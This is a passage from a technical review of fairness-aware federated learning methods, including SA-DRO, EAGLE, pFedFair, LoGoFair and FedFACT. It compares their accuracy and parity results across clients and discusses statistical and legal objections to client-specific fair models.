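| Adult, FACL | 74.5% → 79.0% | 79.1% | 89.7% → 89.1% |
| CelebA, KDE | 65.6% → 69.0% | 69.7% | 88.8% → 88.1% |
| CelebA, FACL | 67.0% → 68.5% | 69.1% | 88.5% → 87.7% |

With SA-DRO, client 1's accuracy on Adult was 0.3 points higher than that of its own local model for KDE and 0.1 points lower for FACL. The paper's claim that SA-DRO made client 1 more accurate than its local models is therefore correct only for KDE, and both differences are far too small to matter. SA-DRO seems to remove most of the accuracy loss from sharing a fair classifier, but client 1 gains little or nothing over training alone.

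In theory, reducing the shift should increase the other clients' error. When labels are certain in the five-branch example, a shared rate of 0.20 lowers client 1's error rate from 0.167 to 0.10 but raises everyone else's from 0.033 to 0.10. The number of wrong decisions rises from 720 to 1,200. Men and women now have the same error rate, so all five clients do too, whatever their mix of men and women. When labels are uncertain, the changes are smaller. The error that parity adds falls from 1.69 to 1.00 points at client 1 and rises from 0.63 to 1.00 points at the others.

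On Adult, average accuracy over the four clients rose from 86.1% to 87.0% with KDE. If the penalised model had already been as accurate as possible for its parity gap, accuracy could have risen only if the gap widened. The gaps did widen slightly, but part of the gain probably came from correcting a model whose predictions had shifted too far toward the majority group.

### Comparing each client with its own best result

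SA-DRO's objective depends on a group's total loss, including errors that no classifier could avoid. A group whose labels are hard to predict can therefore receive more weight even if parity doesn't increase its loss. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* addresses the corresponding problem between clients. If all clients must have equal losses, each client's loss must be at least as high as the lowest loss attainable on the client with the hardest data. Clients with easier data lose accuracy, even when no other client benefits.

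The paper's method, EAGLE, instead compares each client's loss $L_k$ with $L_k^*$, the lowest loss it could reach using only its own data. The difference $r_k = L_k - L_k^*$ is the client's loss gap. With $K$ clients, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\; \frac1K \sum_k \Big[ L_k(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{K-1} \sum_{k' \ne k} \big(r_k(\theta) - r_{k'}(\theta)\big)^2 \Big] .$$

The second term grows when some clients lose more than others by sharing the model. Before training, each client needs an estimate of $L_k^*$, for example from a model it trains alone. In every round, clients report their current loss gaps, and the server calculates a weight for each:

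$$w_k \;=\; 1 + \frac{4\lambda}{K-1} \sum_{k' \ne k} (r_k - r_{k'}) .$$

A client with an above-average gap gets a weight above 1 and multiplies its gradients by this weight during local steps. The server then averages the models as in FedAvg. The weights stay fixed within a round, which avoids extra communication.

EAGLE's objective contains no sensitive attribute, so it does not produce parity. A federation could add a parity penalty and define $L_k^*$ as the loss of client $k$'s own best fair model. The loss gap would then be the extra loss from sharing a fair classifier, which is the quantity in Proposition 4.1 of *pFedFair*. The EAGLE paper does not propose this combination, but the five-branch example shows what it could achieve.

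At the shared rate of 0.10, client 1 has a loss gap of 0.133 and the others have none. With error rates as the loss, the shared rate stays at 0.10 until $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.8, then rises toward 0.20 as $\lambda$ grows. At 0.20, every client is 6.7 points worse off than with its own fair classifier, compared with an average of 2.7 points at 0.10. Equal loss gaps therefore lead to the same compromise as equal group errors. The paper warns of such levelling down when $\lambda$ is too large, with lower variance but worse overall performance and no benefit to the worst-off clients.

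### A fair model for each client

No single rate can suit clients with opposite majorities. *pFedFair* therefore trains a global model for accuracy and lets every client fit a fair model close to it. Its objective is

$$\min_f \; \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \; \min_{f_i} \Big\{ L_i(f) \;+\; \lambda\big[L_i(f_i) + \eta\,\rho_i(f_i)\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda\gamma}{2}\,\lVert f_i - f\rVert^2 \Big\} .$$

- $L_i(f)$ is the loss of the global model at client $i$. It includes no fairness penalty.
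- $L_i(f_i) + \eta\,\rho_i(f_i)$ is the loss of the client's own model plus a penalty for dependence on the sensitive attribute in the client's own data.
- $\lVert f_i - f\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the parameters of the two models, and $\gamma$ determines how strongly it holds them together.
- $\lambda$ determines how much the clients' fair models influence the global one.

The coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies every term that contains $f_i$, so it does not affect which fair model is optimal for a client for a given global model. If $\gamma$ is zero, each client trains its fair model alone. If $\gamma$ is very large, all the models coincide and the method reduces to a single penalised model. The experiments use $\lambda = 0.4$, but $\gamma$ seems to be confused with the fairness coefficient $\eta$ in the paper's list of settings, so the value of $\gamma$ is unclear.

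In each round, a client does the following:

1. It calculates the gradient of the ordinary loss at the global model.
2. It fits its own model by minimising loss, penalty and distance from the global model.
3. It calculates the gradient of the penalised loss at its own model.
4. It updates its copy of the global model with the first gradient plus $\lambda$ times the second, and sends the copy to the server, which averages all the copies.

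The fifth line of the printed algorithm, which corresponds to item 2 here, omits the fairness penalty that appears in the objective. Code that followed this line literally would give clients ordinary personalised models and apply the penalty only to the global model, the reverse of the intended design. The small parity gaps in the results suggest that the actual code includes the penalty.

Lei and colleagues justify the two-part design in Proposition 4.3. If all clients share a labelling rule, a client can get its best fair classifier by starting with the true label probabilities and changing as few predictions as its parity limit requires. All clients can help to learn these probabilities because they share them, and only the changes depend on each client's mix of groups. However, the proposition is about predictions, whereas the algorithm keeps the models' parameters close, which does not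 guarantee similar predictions.

On Adult, pFedFair gave client 1 an accuracy of 84.7% and a parity gap of 0.031:

| Client 1 | Adult, accuracy (gap) | COMPAS, accuracy (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no penalty | 85.1% (0.188) | 65.8% (0.291) |
| Fair model trained alone | 81.9% (0.037) | 63.0% (0.045) |
| pFedMe with the KDE penalty | 81.4% (0.070) | 63.2% (0.088) |
| pFedFair | 84.7% (0.031) | 65.4% (0.051) |

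pFedMe is an earlier method that also fits a model for each client near a global one, but it does not train the global model separately for accuracy. On Adult, pFedFair's accuracy was 0.4 points below the unpenalised shared model at client 1 and 0.5 to 0.6 points below it at the other clients. The earlier calculation with uncertain labels gave a loss of 0.56 points at every client with its own best common rate, so the results fit the theory well.

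The advantage over training alone is less certain. Client 1 gains 2.8 points, but the test set has 3,000 records for five clients, or about 600 each, so the standard error of an accuracy near 85% is about 1.5 points. The gain also does not measure how much the method reduces the majority shift, because a client that trains alone already sets its own rate. The gain more likely comes from learning the label probabilities from all clients' data.

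### Twenty and fifty clients

In larger federations, each client has less data and should benefit more from sharing. Lei and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset with 20 and 50 clients, a fifth of them minority clients. In the main version, every client had an 80/20 mix.

| Clients | Method | Minority clients, accuracy (gap) | Majority clients, accuracy (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fair models trained alone | 75.2% (0.035) | 78.5% (0.028) |
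| 20 | pFedMe with KDE | 78.1% (0.042) | 83.5% (0.032) |
| 20 | pFedFair | 82.5% (0.046) | 86.8% (0.024) |
| 50 | Fair models trained alone | 74.1% (0.043) | 75.5% (0.028) |
| 50 | pFedMe with KDE | 77.7% (0.056) | 82.0% (0.037) |
| 50 | pFedFair | 81.1% (0.047) | 85.2% (0.039) |

With 20 clients, pFedFair was 7.3 points more accurate at minority clients than training alone, and with 50 clients it was 7.0 points more accurate. When the researchers let the mix vary between clients, pFedFair's accuracies changed by less than a point.

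However, both baselines, the locally trained models and pFedMe, are weak at the majority clients. If these clients were 80% women, as the five-client split suggests, predicting a low income for everyone would be about 85.1% accurate and would satisfy parity exactly. Both baselines are less accurate than this constant prediction, and pFedFair with 50 clients only matches it. Results at the minority clients are better evidence, because the constant prediction would be only about 73.4% accurate there.

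The main computational burden is the extra fitting that every client does in every round. For photographs, Lei and colleagues keep it small by training only a linear layer on top of a fixed, pretrained image model. In a test on pooled CelebA data, one pass through the training set took about 15 seconds this way, compared with 331 seconds for a standard image network.

### Correcting the model after training

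Clients can also correct for unfairness after federated training has finished. Zhou and Goel (2025), in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, train an ordinary FedAvg model and let each client correct its own copy. Clients can choose different fairness criteria or sensitive attributes, and no information about these attributes leaves a client.

One of the two corrections changes the yes/no predictions. The client uses a linear program to find the probability of a positive decision for each combination of group and original prediction, or four probabilities for two groups. The program minimises expected loss while meeting the fairness criterion. In the five-branch example, parity would require client 1 to accept all 40 women the model predicts are suitable and a random 22% of the other 360 women. The men's decisions would stay the same, so client 1 would reach its own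 best rate of 0.30.

In the other correction, the client freezes every layer of a neural network except the last, then trains that layer on its own records with a fairness term in the loss. This takes longer but does not require the sensitive attribute at prediction time.

Zhou and Goel tested both corrections with equalized odds, so their results do not measure how much either one reduces the shift toward the majority group. They do show what local correction can make worse. The table gives results for the prediction-changing method, averaged over four clients in the most uneven split. The equalized-odds gap is the difference between the two groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger.

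| Dataset | Accuracy, before → after | Equalized-odds gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.7% → 82.1% | 0.193 → 0.060 |
| COMPAS | 67.0% → 61.0% | 0.418 → 0.088 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 79.0% → 68.4% | 0.342 → 0.044 |
| Chest X-rays | 84.6% → 84.4% | 0.061 → 0.039 |

The medical rows use balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. On the ECG data, the loss was larger still when the data was split more evenly, reaching up to 12.5 points. The averages again hide large differences between clients. One COMPAS client fell from 63.3% to 53.2%, close to random guessing. One reason for the large losses is that the method uses only the yes/no prediction, so it cannot identify borderline cases and has to change some decisions at random.

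Retraining the last layer narrowed the gap much less on the ECG data, only to 0.299, but balanced accuracy rose to 80.3%. Zhou and Goel leave open whether other training settings would narrow the gap further.

### Local and global limits together

Even if every client corrects its model independently, the federation as a whole may still have a parity gap. LoGoFair, by Zhang and colleagues, lets a federation limit both the local gaps and the global one. It also starts from a trained model, but it moves the cutoffs on the model's scores. In addition to the global correction described earlier, each client has its own correction, which moves the cutoff further for whichever group is rarer at that client. The client's majority group can therefore stay close to its original rate.

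To find the corrections, the server keeps a small set of numbers for the global limit, and each client keeps another for its local limit. For parity, each set has two numbers. In every round, clients adjust both sets on held-out records and send back only the change in the global numbers. The server adds up the changes and sends out the result. The method converged within ten rounds in the experiments. It needs extra data, for which Zhang and colleagues used half of the training set.

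They tested it with five clients and very uneven shares of men and women on Adult:

| Limits | Accuracy | Largest local gap | Global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 83.8% | 0.192 | 0.176 |
| Global only | 82.2% | 0.089 | 0.018 |
| Local only | 82.5% | 0.037 | 0.047 |
| Local and global | 82.1% | 0.049 | 0.020 |

Adding the global limit to the local ones lowered accuracy across the whole federation by only 0.4 points, but a minority client could have lost much more. In the five-branch example, strict local and global parity together force client 1 back to the shared rate, whatever the cutoffs. Protecting minority clients therefore requires a fairly loose global limit.

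*FedFACT* extends this approach to more than two labels and groups. One version corrects a trained model, and another works during training. The training version changes how heavily each kind of error is weighted according to the person's group and client. For instance, to raise the women's positive rate at client 1, it would somewhat reduce the loss for predicting "suitable", even for women whom the records mark as unsuitable. The size of this reduction depends on how far the current model exceeds the local and global limits. Each client then combines a shared model with a local one.

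The resulting classifiers do not use the sensitive attribute when they predict. *FedFACT*'s theory also shows that the best classifier at a client may be a random mixture of several fixed ones, so chance could decide some people's outcomes.

### Clusters of similar clients

Clustering clients with a similar mix and training one fair model per cluster is a compromise between one model and many. In the five-branch example, client 1 would have its own cluster, and clients 2 to 5 would share the other model. With more clients, the minority clients could share a model and still benefit from each other's data.

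In a common form of clustered training, the server keeps several models. Each client picks the one that performs best on its data, trains it further and sends it back, and the server averages the copies within each cluster. In *Friends in Unexpected Places*, Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh add a fairness measure to the rule for choosing a cluster, so that clients balance local accuracy against local fairness.

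The training objective used before clients choose a cluster also affects their choice. If all clients share a labelling rule and the models have no fairness penalty, the same classifier is best for everyone, so client 1 gains no accuracy by joining a different cluster from the rest. Once the models satisfy parity, client 1 is much more accurate with a common rate of 0.30 than with one of 0.10, so choosing by accuracy alone would put it in the right cluster.

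Each cluster has less data than the whole federation. It also has its own majority group, so the shift can recur inside it. Corbucci and colleagues tested clusters based on different sensitive attributes rather than opposite majorities, so their results do not show how much accuracy minority clients would gain.

### Objections to client-specific models

The same applicant may get different decisions at different clients. In the five-branch example with separate fair classifiers, every suitable man would get an offer at client 1, but only one in three would at the other branches. That would be hard to defend within a single company, and applicants who knew about it would apply to client 1. The objection is weaker for independent banks or hospitals, which already use different rules. A company that insists on one rule could use SA-DRO, but it would make more errors at the branches where the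 majority group predominates.

Small clients also estimate their parity gaps poorly. If 50 clients split the Adult experiment's 12,000 training records equally, each would have 240, and with an 80/20 mix the smaller group would have 48. Even if both groups had the same underlying positive-prediction rate of 20%, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 0.06. LoGoFair's results on Adult point to the same problem. With the limits on the global and local gaps both set to zero, the global gap on test data was 0.004, but the largest local gap was 0.044.

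Some clients lack the records needed to measure fairness. In one very uneven split of COMPAS by Zhou and Goel, a client with 822 records had none for African-American defendants who did not reoffend, so it could not calculate their false positive rate. Zhou and Goel left such extreme splits out of their experiments.

Clients can reduce this problem by sharing statistics. If men and women each have the same distribution of features at every client, the federation can estimate each group's scores from all clients' records. A client then needs only its own proportions of men and women to choose a suitable rate. If these distributions differ between clients, the shared estimates could be wrong for the small client, and it would have no easy way to detect the error.

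Using the attribute at prediction time may be unlawful in some settings. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate cutoffs for men and women, as in LoGoFair, could violate this rule if a hiring model counts as such a test. Zhou and Goel's prediction-changing method raises the same concern.

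Companies can avoid explicit group cutoffs with last-layer retraining, pFedFair or the training version of *FedFACT*. These methods still use the attribute during training, so companies would need legal advice about that too. Lipton and colleagues found that an attribute-blind model may also reach parity less accurately and apply the correction to the wrong people.

Finally, local parity may not produce global parity, as with the separate classifiers in the five-branch example. If each client is an independent employer, local parity may be all that anyone requires. But a regulator that looks at a whole company would find the remaining gap, and closing it would remove client 1's gain.

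### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What it changes | Models | Attribute needed at prediction | Evidence on minority clients | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DRO | Weight of each group | One | No | Client 1 on Adult rises from 74.8% to 79.3% | More errors for the majority group |
| EAGLE | Weight of each client | One | No | None with a parity penalty | Higher losses at other clients |
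| pFedFair | Fair model fitted at each client | One per client | No | Client 1 on Adult reaches 84.7% with a gap of 0.031 | Extra training in every round |
| Changing predictions, Zhou and Goel | Each client's decisions after training | One, with a correction per client | Yes | None for parity | Up to 12.5 points of average balanced accuracy |
| Last-layer retraining, Zhou and Goel | Last layer at each client | One per client | No | None for parity | Often a small improvement in fairness |
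| LoGoFair | Cutoffs for each group and client | One, with cutoffs per client | Yes | Largest local gap, but no accuracy by client | Held-out data at every client |
| *FedFACT*, training version | Cost of errors for each group and client | Shared and local models combined | No | Fairness at the worst client, but no comparison with pFedFair | More complex training |
| Clustering | Which clients share a model | One per cluster | Depends on the model | None for clients with opposite majorities | Less data per model |
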